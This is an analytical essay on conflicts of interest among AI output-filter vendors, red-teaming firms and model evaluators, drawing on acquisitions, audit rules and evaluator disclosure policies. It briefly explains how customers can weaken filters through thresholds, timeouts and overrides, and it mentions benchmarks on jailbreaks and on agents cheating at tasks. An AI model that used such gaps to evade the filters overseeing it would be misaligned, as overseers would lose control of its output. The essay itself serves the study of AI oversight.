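Meta still controlled the funding, and many fact-checkers came to depend on it. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end the programme in the United States and have users write notes on misleading posts instead. He said the fact-checkers were too politically biased. They rejected the charge and pointed out that Meta alone had decided what happened to the posts they reviewed.

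Meta could therefore end the American programme without ever having told a fact-checker what to conclude. This power can still affect individual verdicts. Suppose a fact-checker receives $400,000 a year from Meta, and each verdict that embarrasses the company raises the chance of losing that income by 0.01 percentage points. One such verdict has an expected cost of $40, which an honest organization would easily ignore. But 1,000 of them would raise the chance by about 10 percentage points, at an expected cost of $40,000. The organization might then choose safer subjects or soften its general approach, even though nobody had pressed it about any particular post.

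If Meta would have ended the programme whatever the verdicts were, for example to save money, a fact-checker could still lose its income without warning, but it would have no reason to soften its verdicts. Zuckerberg's explanation made it more plausible that the verdicts influenced the decision, because he connected the decision to how the fact-checkers had judged posts.

The programme has continued elsewhere. In September 2026, the news agency AFP was still checking facts for Meta in Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region. AFP disclosed this at the end of its report on the Barcelona lawsuit, so readers could see that it had a financial relationship with a company it was covering. Fact-checkers in those regions may have kept full control of their verdicts, but they have seen Meta end the same arrangement in its home market.

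### What carries over to automated filters

The clearest parallel with outsourced moderation is that filters such as Alice's and AWS's also enforce policies that the customer sets. A customer that evaluates such a filter against its own labeled examples is measuring how well the filter agrees with the customer's judgments, as Facebook did. If the vendor then retrains the filter on the customer's corrections, the filter will learn the customer's blind spots along with its legitimate preferences.

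Filter vendors may also depend on a few customers, as outsourcing firms do. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1000 jobs* describes how a few American technology companies provide a large share of the work in Kenya's outsourcing industry. A filter vendor that serves developers could be similarly dependent, because only a small number of companies build leading AI models. Vendors that serve deployers, such as shops and banks, have many more potential customers. Private companies seldom publish the figures needed to determine how concentrated their income is.

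Large developers can also replace an outside vendor with their own AI, as Meta is doing. Anthropic and OpenAI already build filters for their own products. A vendor negotiating with such a company has to offer something the company can't easily make, or accept the company's terms.

Moderation contractors largely supplied people, who worked in the client's software and under the client's procedures. A filter vendor supplies its own detector and can sell it to many customers at little extra cost. Losing a customer wouldn't force it to dismiss 1,108 people, so it could refuse an unreasonable demand more easily than Sama could, as long as no one customer supplied most of its income.

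A customer can, however, replace a filter much faster than a team of moderators. When Sama's moderators threatened to strike in 2019, their leader, Daniel Motaung, reasoned that Facebook couldn't replace them all within a month. (Sama dismissed him within weeks, accusing him of misconduct that had put its relationship with Facebook at "great risk".) A filter vendor has far less time to negotiate if its customer uses a gateway.

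Labor conditions differ almost completely between human moderation and automated filtering. Filtering software doesn't depend on moderators who develop post-traumatic stress, work night shifts or quit after a year, and it can apply the same threshold to every output without the confusion that near-daily instructions caused in Phoenix. It would also avoid some of the worst failures in outsourced moderation, which came from low pay, exhaustion and impossible time limits. The people who label a filter's training data may still face similar conditions, as Sama's second contract suggests.

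Outsiders also learned about the industry from its workers. The public knows about the accuracy score in Phoenix, the 50-second target in Nairobi and the discouraged questions because dozens of moderators broke their confidentiality agreements or described their work in court. A filter vendor may employ only a few engineers who know how a customer has set its thresholds, so if the customer asked for a dangerously lenient filter, far fewer people could disclose it.

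## Who owns the filter vendors and whose models they depend on

Since 2024, larger companies have bought many of the young firms that filter or test AI systems. An owner can replace a firm's managers, change its product or shut it down, which gives it more control than a customer, who can complain or leave. The deals show who owns the firms, but nobody has measured whether a takeover made a filter stricter or more lenient. Some likely effects can be inferred from the cases of Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and Sentropy, a moderation company.

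### Takeovers since 2024

Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight takeovers of AI security start-ups in 18 months, together worth more than $2 billion. The table shows six of them and three deals from 2026. Some prices are estimates. Check Point, for example, did not disclose the price it paid for Lakera, according to CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera*.

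| Firm | Main product | Buyer | Announced | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Testing of AI models | Cisco | August 2024 | About $500 million |
| Protect AI | Security checks on AI models | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million |
| Prompt Security | Monitoring of how staff use AI | SentinelOne | August 2025 | About $250 million |
| CalypsoAI | Live filtering | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
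| Lakera | Live filtering and testing | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300 million |
| Pangea | Detection of attacks on AI systems | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million |
| Promptfoo | Testing of AI applications | OpenAI | March 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Enkrypt AI | Security and compliance checks | Anaconda | August 2026 | Not reported |
| Haize Labs | Testing, filtering and monitoring | Beacon Software | September 2026 | Undisclosed |

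All the buyers from 2024 and 2025 sell security products to businesses, though Cisco is better known for network equipment. OpenAI is a developer. Beacon is a deployer, since it owns 45 software companies and is putting AI into their products and operations. Anaconda doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. It bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features to a platform that companies use to build AI software, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Its customers are therefore mostly deployers.

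### Security companies as owners

A filter vendor bought by a security company can stay organizationally independent of model developers, because security companies usually have no model of their own to protect. Being bought can also make the vendor less dependent on any one customer. Forrester says small vendors seek safety by joining large ones, partly because a young company can't meet every country's rules on where to store data and whom to employ.

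Suppose a stand-alone vendor has ten customers who each pay it $1 million a year. If one threatens to leave over a strict filter setting, the vendor risks losing 10% of its revenue. If a security company with $2 billion in revenue owns the vendor, the same $1 million is only 0.05% of the owner's revenue. The owner can afford to keep the setting strict, and it can keep paying the vendor's engineers if the customer leaves.

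The advantage shrinks if the customer buys other things from the owner. A bank that pays $1 million for the filter may pay another $20 million for firewalls, and it can threaten to move both contracts elsewhere. It is less likely to do that than to drop the filter alone, because replacing firewalls is much harder than editing a gateway's configuration file. If strict filtering lowered the chance of keeping the $1 million filter contract by 10 percentage points, it would cost a stand-alone vendor an expected $100,000. If it lowered the chance of keeping the whole $21 million by 0.2 points, it would cost the security company an expected $42,000, but a drop of one point would cost $210,000. A large owner can therefore resist pressure from small customers, but it may accommodate its largest accounts more than a small vendor would.

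A security company that buys a filter vendor may also change what the vendor works on. Forrester attributes these deals to dangers such as manipulated prompts, tampered models and leaked data, which mostly threaten the customer. A filter built for this market could become very good at protecting customers such as banks without getting better at protecting other people, such as a teenager whose face appears in a deepfake.

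### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

A developer that owns a filter or testing firm has a commercial interest in the results. If its filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of its own model's answers and five in 1,000 of a rival's, deployers will find the rival's model less useful and may switch. The gap could be unintentional, since the developer has far more of its own model's answers to train the filter on, but it would have little commercial reason to close the gap.

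OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is the clearest case of a developer buying a firm that tested its rivals. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 and built a free, open-source program that sends hostile prompts to an AI application and grades the answers. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 programmers had used the program by the time of the sale, as had teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. The company had 23 employees at the time.

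Promptfoo mainly tests systems and does not filter live outputs for most of its users, but it has some filtering products. Sacra, an investment research company, reports that Promptfoo can turn the weaknesses it finds into rules that block a live system's inputs and outputs. It can also connect to filters from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. A biased test could lead a deployer to pick a worse model or trust a filter that misses too much, though it would not release a harmful answer by itself.

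OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on March 9. It said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, and would continue the open-source project. OpenAI's announcement did not mention rival developers' models, but Webster and D'Angelo wrote in their own announcement that Promptfoo would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". Neither announcement described anything that would hold OpenAI to these promises.

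One objection, from Brightmoor (2026), is that a company can no longer honestly tell a regulator that it tested its OpenAI system with an independent tool, even if the tool works exactly as before. Brightmoor doesn't allege that the tests have become less rigorous.

TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo*, a commentary from a company that makes AI agents, argues that Promptfoo was valuable because it was neutral. It notes that OpenAI had announced no barrier between the team that maintains the free program and the one that sells Frontier. Users could copy the code and continue without OpenAI, but TinyFish doubts that they could easily recreate a community of 248 contributors. Promptfoo may not have been fully independent even before the acquisition. TinyFish's *Who Owns the Trust Layer* says that one of Promptfoo's earlier investors also owned a model that the program tested.

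Open code makes some kinds of bias hard to hide. If OpenAI added a rule that gave its own models better grades, an outside programmer could find it. A biased choice of tests would be harder to prove. Suppose Promptfoo's engineers know of 100 new attacks that work mainly on OpenAI's models and 100 that work mainly on a rival's. If they add 60 of the first group and 90 of the second to the tests, every test result will be accurate, but the rival will look worse than it should.

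The grader is another possible source of bias. TinyFish reports that the program's default grader for hostile tests already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 when the company agreed to the sale. A deployer can check for this bias by having another developer's model grade the same answers. For example, the GPT-5 grader might fail 40 of 1,000 answers from an OpenAI model and 60 of 1,000 from a rival, while the second grader fails 55 of each. This would show that the choice of grader affects the ranking, and people would have to read the disputed answers to find out which grader was right.

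OpenAI has kept the open-source project going so far. On June 3, OpenAI (2026) said that it was winding down Evals, its testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead. According to its guide, customers can run Promptfoo on their own computers and choose the model provider. Those customers are moving from one OpenAI-owned tool to another that is more flexible. The loss of independence mainly affects people who used Promptfoo to compare OpenAI with its rivals. The promise to support those rivals will be harder to keep if one of them beats OpenAI in a market that Frontier depends on.

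### How Scale AI's customers reacted to Meta

When an AI developer buys a stake in a vendor, the developer's rivals may stop using that vendor. This seems to have happened to Scale AI, a comparable business that prepares training data for AI companies rather than filtering outputs. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, and Reuters reported that Google planned to leave too (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

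OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence than its timing suggests, because the company said it had begun winding down the work before Meta's investment in Scale, as it needed more specialized data. Just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief had said the company intended to continue with Scale. But VnExpress' *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* reports that contractors also saw projects for several of Meta's rivals pause. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said Scale remained "unequivocally, an independent company". TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that Scale later laid off hundreds of people.

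The reported worry was that Meta might learn through Scale how its rivals were building their models. A filter vendor could raise the same worry, because it sees what users ask a model and where the model fails. A developer wouldn't want a competitor to have that information, even if the competitor held only a minority stake in the vendor and promised not to look.

When rivals leave, the vendor also becomes more financially dependent on its new shareholder. Suppose a vendor earns $30 million a year from the developer that buys a stake, $40 million from rival developers and $30 million from deployers. If all the rivals leave, the shareholder goes from providing 30% of the vendor's income to providing 50%, without spending any more on filtering. The risk of losing the rivals' $40 million gives the shareholder some reason not to interfere with the vendor, if it cares about that income.

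### When a deployer buys its supplier

A deployer may buy a vendor to use its staff and technology only for the deployer's own products. Sentropy sold companies software that detected online harassment. The software checked what people wrote, not what AI models produced, but customers relied on it much as a deployer relies on an output filter. Discord, a chat service with more than 150 million monthly users, bought Sentropy in July 2021.

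Sentropy had shut down its product for individual users on July 1. It kept its two business products, Detect and Defend, online only until September 30, according to Game Developer. Business customers therefore had about 11 weeks from the announcement to find a replacement, though TechSpot's *Discord merges anti-harassment AI software company Sentropy* reports that Sentropy promised to support them during the transition.

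Discord's users may well have benefited from the purchase, since specialists in detecting harassment now worked full time on their service. The other customers lost the product through no fault of their own, and paying on time or accepting every strict setting would not have prevented it.

Haize Labs could follow a similar path. It had worked on testing and safeguards for leading developers and sold monitoring software to large companies. According to Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, Haize's team is now Beacon's applied AI research group, and its chief executive, Leonard Tang, will run the AI system that Beacon installs across the companies it owns. These companies serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, including campgrounds and construction firms.

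Inside Beacon, the team no longer has to win contracts from developers, so it may judge their models more freely. But it is no longer organizationally independent of deployers, because one now owns it. If Beacon's managers want fewer blocked answers on a campground's booking page, the team can't turn down the customer and look for another.

### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

A shareholder can create a conflict of interest even if its stake is far too small to give it control. Goodfire is a research and assessment company, so it offers only indirect evidence about filter vendors. It develops tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* names Anthropic among the investors in a funding round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The round took place in April 2025 and was Anthropic's first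 investment in another start-up, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*.

AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code* puts Anthropic's contribution to Goodfire at $1 million, which would have bought less than 2% of the company. The money came through a fund that Anthropic had set up with Menlo Ventures. That fund had already backed Goodfire at an earlier stage, so the connection was somewhat closer than the sum suggests.

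In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside groups to assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. If Anthropic has kept its shares in Goodfire, it partly owns a company that is now examining its main competitor's models. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses the case to criticize evaluators' standards on ownership, but acknowledges that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

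Anthropic's stake in Goodfire probably matters less than OpenAI's own relationship with the company. Anthropic would benefit from a report that embarrassed OpenAI, but Goodfire's managers would gain little from writing one unless Anthropic could reward or direct them. OpenAI has more to offer, since it had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. If a harsh assessment lowered the chance of a future sale at that price by one percentage point, it would cost Goodfire's shareholders an expected $50 million. Anthropic is one of those shareholders, so its stake also gives it a reason not to want a harsh assessment.

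Mowshowitz (2026) relates in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. This is some evidence that Goodfire's managers care about staying separate, though a company may also refuse an offer in the hope of a better one. OpenAI says that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and that Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. For that kind of work, Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire raises a question of confidentiality at least as much as one of bias. Meta's large stake in Scale also raised a question of confidentiality.

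### Dependence on a developer's model

A vendor can be financially and organizationally independent, as defined here, and still rely on a developer's model to run its filter. That developer may also compete with the vendor by giving away its own filter.

Suppose a vendor charges deployers $1.00 for every 1,000 answers it checks and pays $0.60 of that to the developer whose model does the checking. If the developer raises its price to $0.90, the vendor's margin falls from $0.40 to $0.10. The vendor can't easily charge more if the developer also offers a free filter, as OpenAI does. Even if the developer never mentions how strict the filter should be, a vendor in this position might hesitate to publish a finding that the developer's model produces more harmful answers than rival models do.

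Some organizations that refuse money from AI developers still accept free access to their models. AVERI, which audits AI developers, takes no cash from the leading AI companies or their executives. But it accepts free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor has to use the models it audits, and free access reduces the money it has to raise. Because AVERI has six suppliers, it can keep working if one withdraws access, unless that is the company it wants to audit.

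A developer can also change a filter's strictness by accident when it updates the model the filter uses. An answer that scored 0.52 on the old version might score 0.47 on the new one. If the threshold is 0.5, the filter will now let the answer through, although neither the vendor nor the deployer has changed a setting. The vendor can avoid this by staying on the old version, but only until the developer retires it.

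A filter built on the same model it checks may share that model's blind spots. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 harmful answers because it fails to recognize that they are harmful. A filter built on an unrelated model might miss 100 of them, while a filter built on the chatbot's own model might miss 400. An accuracy figure from tests on other models' answers would not show this difference.

There are good reasons to accept some of this dependence. A small vendor can't afford to train a leading model, and access to one can make its filter much better. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, had privileged access to Google's Gemini that helped it detect malicious instructions written in ordinary language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*.

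A vendor can reduce its dependence on a model's developer by running a downloadable model such as Llama Guard on its own computers, because the developer can't raise the price of that copy or change how it scores answers. The vendor could instead keep a second developer's model ready, but it would have to set a separate threshold for each model and test both regularly so that switching doesn't suddenly make its filter stricter or more lenient.

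## Contract terms, disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules

A filter vendor that no developer or deployer owns can still give up much of its independence by contract. Vendors rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so most of the evidence is indirect. Manuals show which settings customers control, and organizations that evaluate AI models have published some of the terms they work under. Evaluators report on models but don't block their answers, so applying their experience to filter vendors is an inference.

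### Who can change the filter and who sees the changes

A contract could set a minimum strictness that the customer can't go below without the vendor's consent. Microsoft's approval rule works roughly like this, but most vendors leave the choice to the customer.

A contract clause on the filter's threshold would also have to cover other ways of loosening the filter. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful answers and the filter catches 90. The customer then keeps the agreed threshold but waits less time for the filter's verdict, so 5% of all answers go out unchecked. If those answers are typical, the filter now misses 14 or 15 harmful answers instead of 10. Settings that apply during outages or to single requests can also let more harmful answers through.

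The vendor can also change the filter by updating it. A US government contractor that rents its filter can't meet the new seven-day reporting rule unless the vendor tells it when an update weakens the filter, so vendors' contracts may well come to require that notice.

Overrides, which are decisions to skip the check or release an answer the filter would have blocked, are harder to control than the threshold. A contract could require the software to send an outside auditor a copy of the log that a filter such as Alice's keeps for the customer. To protect users' privacy, the copy could omit the text and show each answer's score, the threshold, and who changed or bypassed it. The auditor could then count how often the customer released answers above the agreed threshold.

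### What a vendor may publish

Some software licenses forbid customers from publishing performance tests without the seller's permission, which lets the seller suppress bad results. AWS's service terms, by contrast, have allowed customers to publish tests if they include enough detail for others to repeat them. Filter vendors usually have to keep their customers' information confidential. A customer may have good reason to hide its block rate, because it could reveal how often its users ask for forbidden material.

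METR, a non-profit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material.

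METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR still disagreed publicly with Anthropic under these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning level.

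A filter vendor could ask for a similar right. It might keep each customer's settings confidential but report every year how many customers chose settings less strict than it recommended, and how many left the filter in a mode that blocks nothing. The public would learn how common lenient settings are, though users still couldn't tell which chatbots had them.

### A vendor with one large customer

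A right to publish is of little use if the vendor can't afford to lose a customer by using it. For example, a vendor might earn $10 million a year, 40% of it from one customer, and spend $9 million, including $500,000 to serve that customer. If the customer left, the vendor's annual profit of $1 million would become a loss of $2.5 million.

The customer now asks the vendor to drop its minimum strictness. If refusing raises the chance of losing the customer by 15 percentage points, it costs the vendor an expected $525,000 in profit over the next year. If the chance that anyone will discover and punish the leniency is 2%, the penalty would have to be more than $26 million to outweigh that loss, which is over two and a half years of the vendor's revenue. Refusing the same request from a customer a tenth of the size would cost an expected $52,500, and the vendor would stay profitable if that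 customer left.

The notice period determines how long the vendor can survive after the customer cancels. With $1 million in the bank and no new customers, the vendor would run out of money about six months after receiving a 30-day notice. With a 12-month notice, it would last nearly 22 months because the customer would keep paying for the first year. A long notice period could leave the customer stuck with a bad filter, so the customer would probably want the right to leave sooner if the filter failed an agreed accuracy test.

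A contract could also forbid the customer from leaving over the vendor's refusal to loosen the filter. That would be hard to enforce, because the two sides can disagree about the reason, as Meta and Sama did. A customer can also let a contract expire without giving a reason.

EU law sets a warning level for this kind of dependence in financial auditing. An auditor that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must tell that company's audit committee and discuss safeguards. The vendor in this example is far above that level, but the rule doesn't apply to it.

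Some AI evaluators voluntarily disclose their financial dependence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the non-profit, which evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. This money came as unrestricted donations, and none of it came from the companies themselves. Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026.

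The 38% total is close to the vendor's 40%, but Transluce is probably in a safer position because separate donors are less likely to withdraw together than a single customer is to leave. The donors may still care about the results, since many employees own shares in their employer. The policy also counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% need not include a gift from someone who had left Anthropic with valuable shares a week earlier.

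### Why evaluators want to be invited back

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money, because only the developer can grant access to its unreleased models and internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) explains that developers typically grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that wants access again therefore has a reason to soften its wording or postpone examining the subject most awkward for the developer.

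Even a small risk to future access can matter to an evaluator. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of inviting an evaluator back each year, and never does so again after the first year it doesn't. The evaluator can expect nine more assessments on average. If a blunt report lowers the chance of only the next invitation to 80%, the expected number falls to eight. Evaluators who believe that their work makes AI safer might soften a report to avoid that loss, even without a financial motive.

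Brundage, who led the paper, also runs AVERI and so has an interest in more auditing. The paper's proposals would nonetheless restrict auditors as well as developers. They include mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, but the developer would still control access whoever paid. Standard terms could help more if they guaranteed the evaluator's access for several years ahead.

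A filter vendor that serves deployers has less to fear from criticizing a model developer, because it mainly needs the text it is checking. But it may want to test a new model before release so that its filter is ready on the first day. If it has criticized the developer, the developer could deny it early access while a competitor gets a head start of several weeks.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to write common rules for these problems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published a standard called AEF-1 on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*, a page that also says Transluce founded and chairs the forum. The standard has four main conditions on independence:

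- The developer under evaluation must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.
- It must disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it.
- It must answer a checklist, which includes whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

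AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. It also calls for evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue after an unflattering report. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

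The letter would let companies remove material from a report only temporarily and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's report was broader. The letter isn't binding, so an evaluator that wants access may have to accept weaker terms.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman questions whether these evaluators are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that the forum's twelve members are closely tied to the companies they want to oversee. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had a similar relationship with environmental inspectors.

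Some people involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman replied in a second post on December 3, arguing that the standard was full of loopholes.

The checklist covers only current jobs, so it misses people who have recently left a developer, recently consulted for one, or are discussing a job with one. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, considers competing interests from the previous 48 months. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

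AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't expressly bar control by its rivals. OpenAI could control an evaluator that was assessing Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI held. (Bak-Coleman's example is Anthropic's stake in Goodfire.) Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

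Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues, lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret, and cannot address conflicts of interest created by the hope of future access.

The complaint about recent jobs seems right, and the forum could fix this by adding a look-back period to the checklist. Evaluators can also disclose more than the checklist requires, as METR did with the job talks, which Bak-Coleman learned about from METR's own disclosures. Transluce's policy bars people from evaluating a developer in which they or their spouse have a significant financial interest. It also requires Transluce to disclose funding from the developer's immediate competitors.

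Shared donors and shared careers are a harder problem. Many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that build them, and excluding them all might leave evaluators who are independent but easy to mislead. One possible compromise, based on the heart associations' rule, is to let such people help with the tests but not decide the conclusions. This wouldn't help with shared donors, because that conflict affects the whole organization, which can't recuse itself from its own report.

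Filter vendors could adopt parts of AEF-1, such as publishing a conflict-of-interest policy and disclosing their owners. Vendors that sell filters to AI companies couldn't adopt the letter's ban on other significant business with those companies, because those sales are their main business.

### Article 37 and the White House Accord

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit during the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

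Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. Gujarat also limited auditors' tenure, more strictly than Article 37 does, but auditors still filed false reports.

In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The original text had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

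| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which will check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

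The Accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that it also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from a stricter definition, but the Accord does omit these rules. Desai cites an evaluator that helped design the safety controls it is now reviewing. Article 37 would normally make such a firm wait 12 months, while the Accord lets the company that hires the evaluator decide.

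The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Article 37 | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | None | Voluntary |
| Other business with the audited company | No related services for 12 months before and after | No other significant business | Not defined |
| Length of the relationship | At most ten years in a row | No limit | Not defined |
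| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Banned | Not defined |

None of these rules limits how a filter vendor deals with the customers it filters for. Article 37 affects a vendor only if it wants to audit a platform that it also supplies. The Accord would not prevent such an audit, so a developer could apparently hire its filter vendor to audit its safeguards. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on qualifications and independence for outside evaluators, but the workshop concerned people who evaluate models, not companies that filter their outputs.

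### Which rules would suit filter vendors

A ban on fees that depend on the result would be easy to adapt to filtering services. A vendor shouldn't earn a bonus for a low or high block rate. The ban would need careful wording, because a bonus for accuracy, like the one in Gujarat, may make an inspector more honest. A rule could ban bonuses based on how much a filter blocks but allow them for accuracy, as long as someone other than the vendor or the payer measures it.

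The ban on other services would work best if it only barred suppliers from certifying their own filters. If it covered everything a vendor sells, a security company would have to choose between selling firewalls to a bank and selling it a filter. The bank could then no longer threaten both contracts at once, but the rule might also deter the owners that can best afford to refuse a small customer.

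Limits on how long a vendor can serve a customer are a poor fit for filtering services, because a forced change would discard the work of adjusting the filter to that customer's traffic. Replacing the filter's auditor every few years would make more sense.

An audit of a filter should also expire quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A customer can change a filter's threshold in minutes, so the audit certificate should state the threshold and filter version tested, and it should lapse if either changes.

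### Gray Swan's ranking of AI models

Some companies that sell AI filters also publish safety scores for AI models. Gray Swan, whose filter LiteLLM's gateway supports, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 78 model releases on 17 benchmarks, which measure risks such as how easily people can trick a model into helping with chemical weapons and how often an AI agent cheats on a task.

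Gray Swan has conflicting incentives when it scores models. Deployers are more likely to buy a filter if the models look unsafe, so a bad score helps Gray Swan sell its products. But if the model's developer is a customer or might become one, Gray Swan could lose business by giving it a bad score.

In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, people tried to break the safeguards of 24 anonymous models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break, failing in 11.4% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the most resistant model. On December 2, the tracker added results for the same model on another test under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests a version with Gray Swan's own safety technology. If so, Gray Swan was grading its own product on its own test. The score may be accurate, but readers have to rely on the company's own report.

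Gray Swan says that its own researchers write the tracker's benchmarks, and it publishes its method, the date of each measurement, a log of changes and an independence policy. The latest changes include a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, which suggests that Meta contributed to it in some way. Gray Swan doesn't list its customers on the tracker's front page or disclose there whether any of the developers it scores pays the company.

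Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are unfair to a particular model. A second organization could check a random sample of the questions and answers under a confidentiality agreement. The public contests are harder to bias because thousands of outsiders choose the attacks. The November contest had 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts.

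Gray Swan's tracker would be more useful to a deployer choosing a filter if it showed results for every vendor's filter on the same model, but Gray Swan would then be ranking its direct competitors. Security companies face the same conflict when they test rivals' filters, as Unit 42 did.

### Why disclosure may not change behavior

Disclosure tells people about a conflict of interest without removing it. People knew that factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors, yet false reports were common. A vendor that discloses that one customer provides 40% of its revenue would still lose $3.5 million in yearly profit if that customer left. Disclosure discourages leniency only if it leads someone to check the filter more often or punish a lenient vendor more severely.

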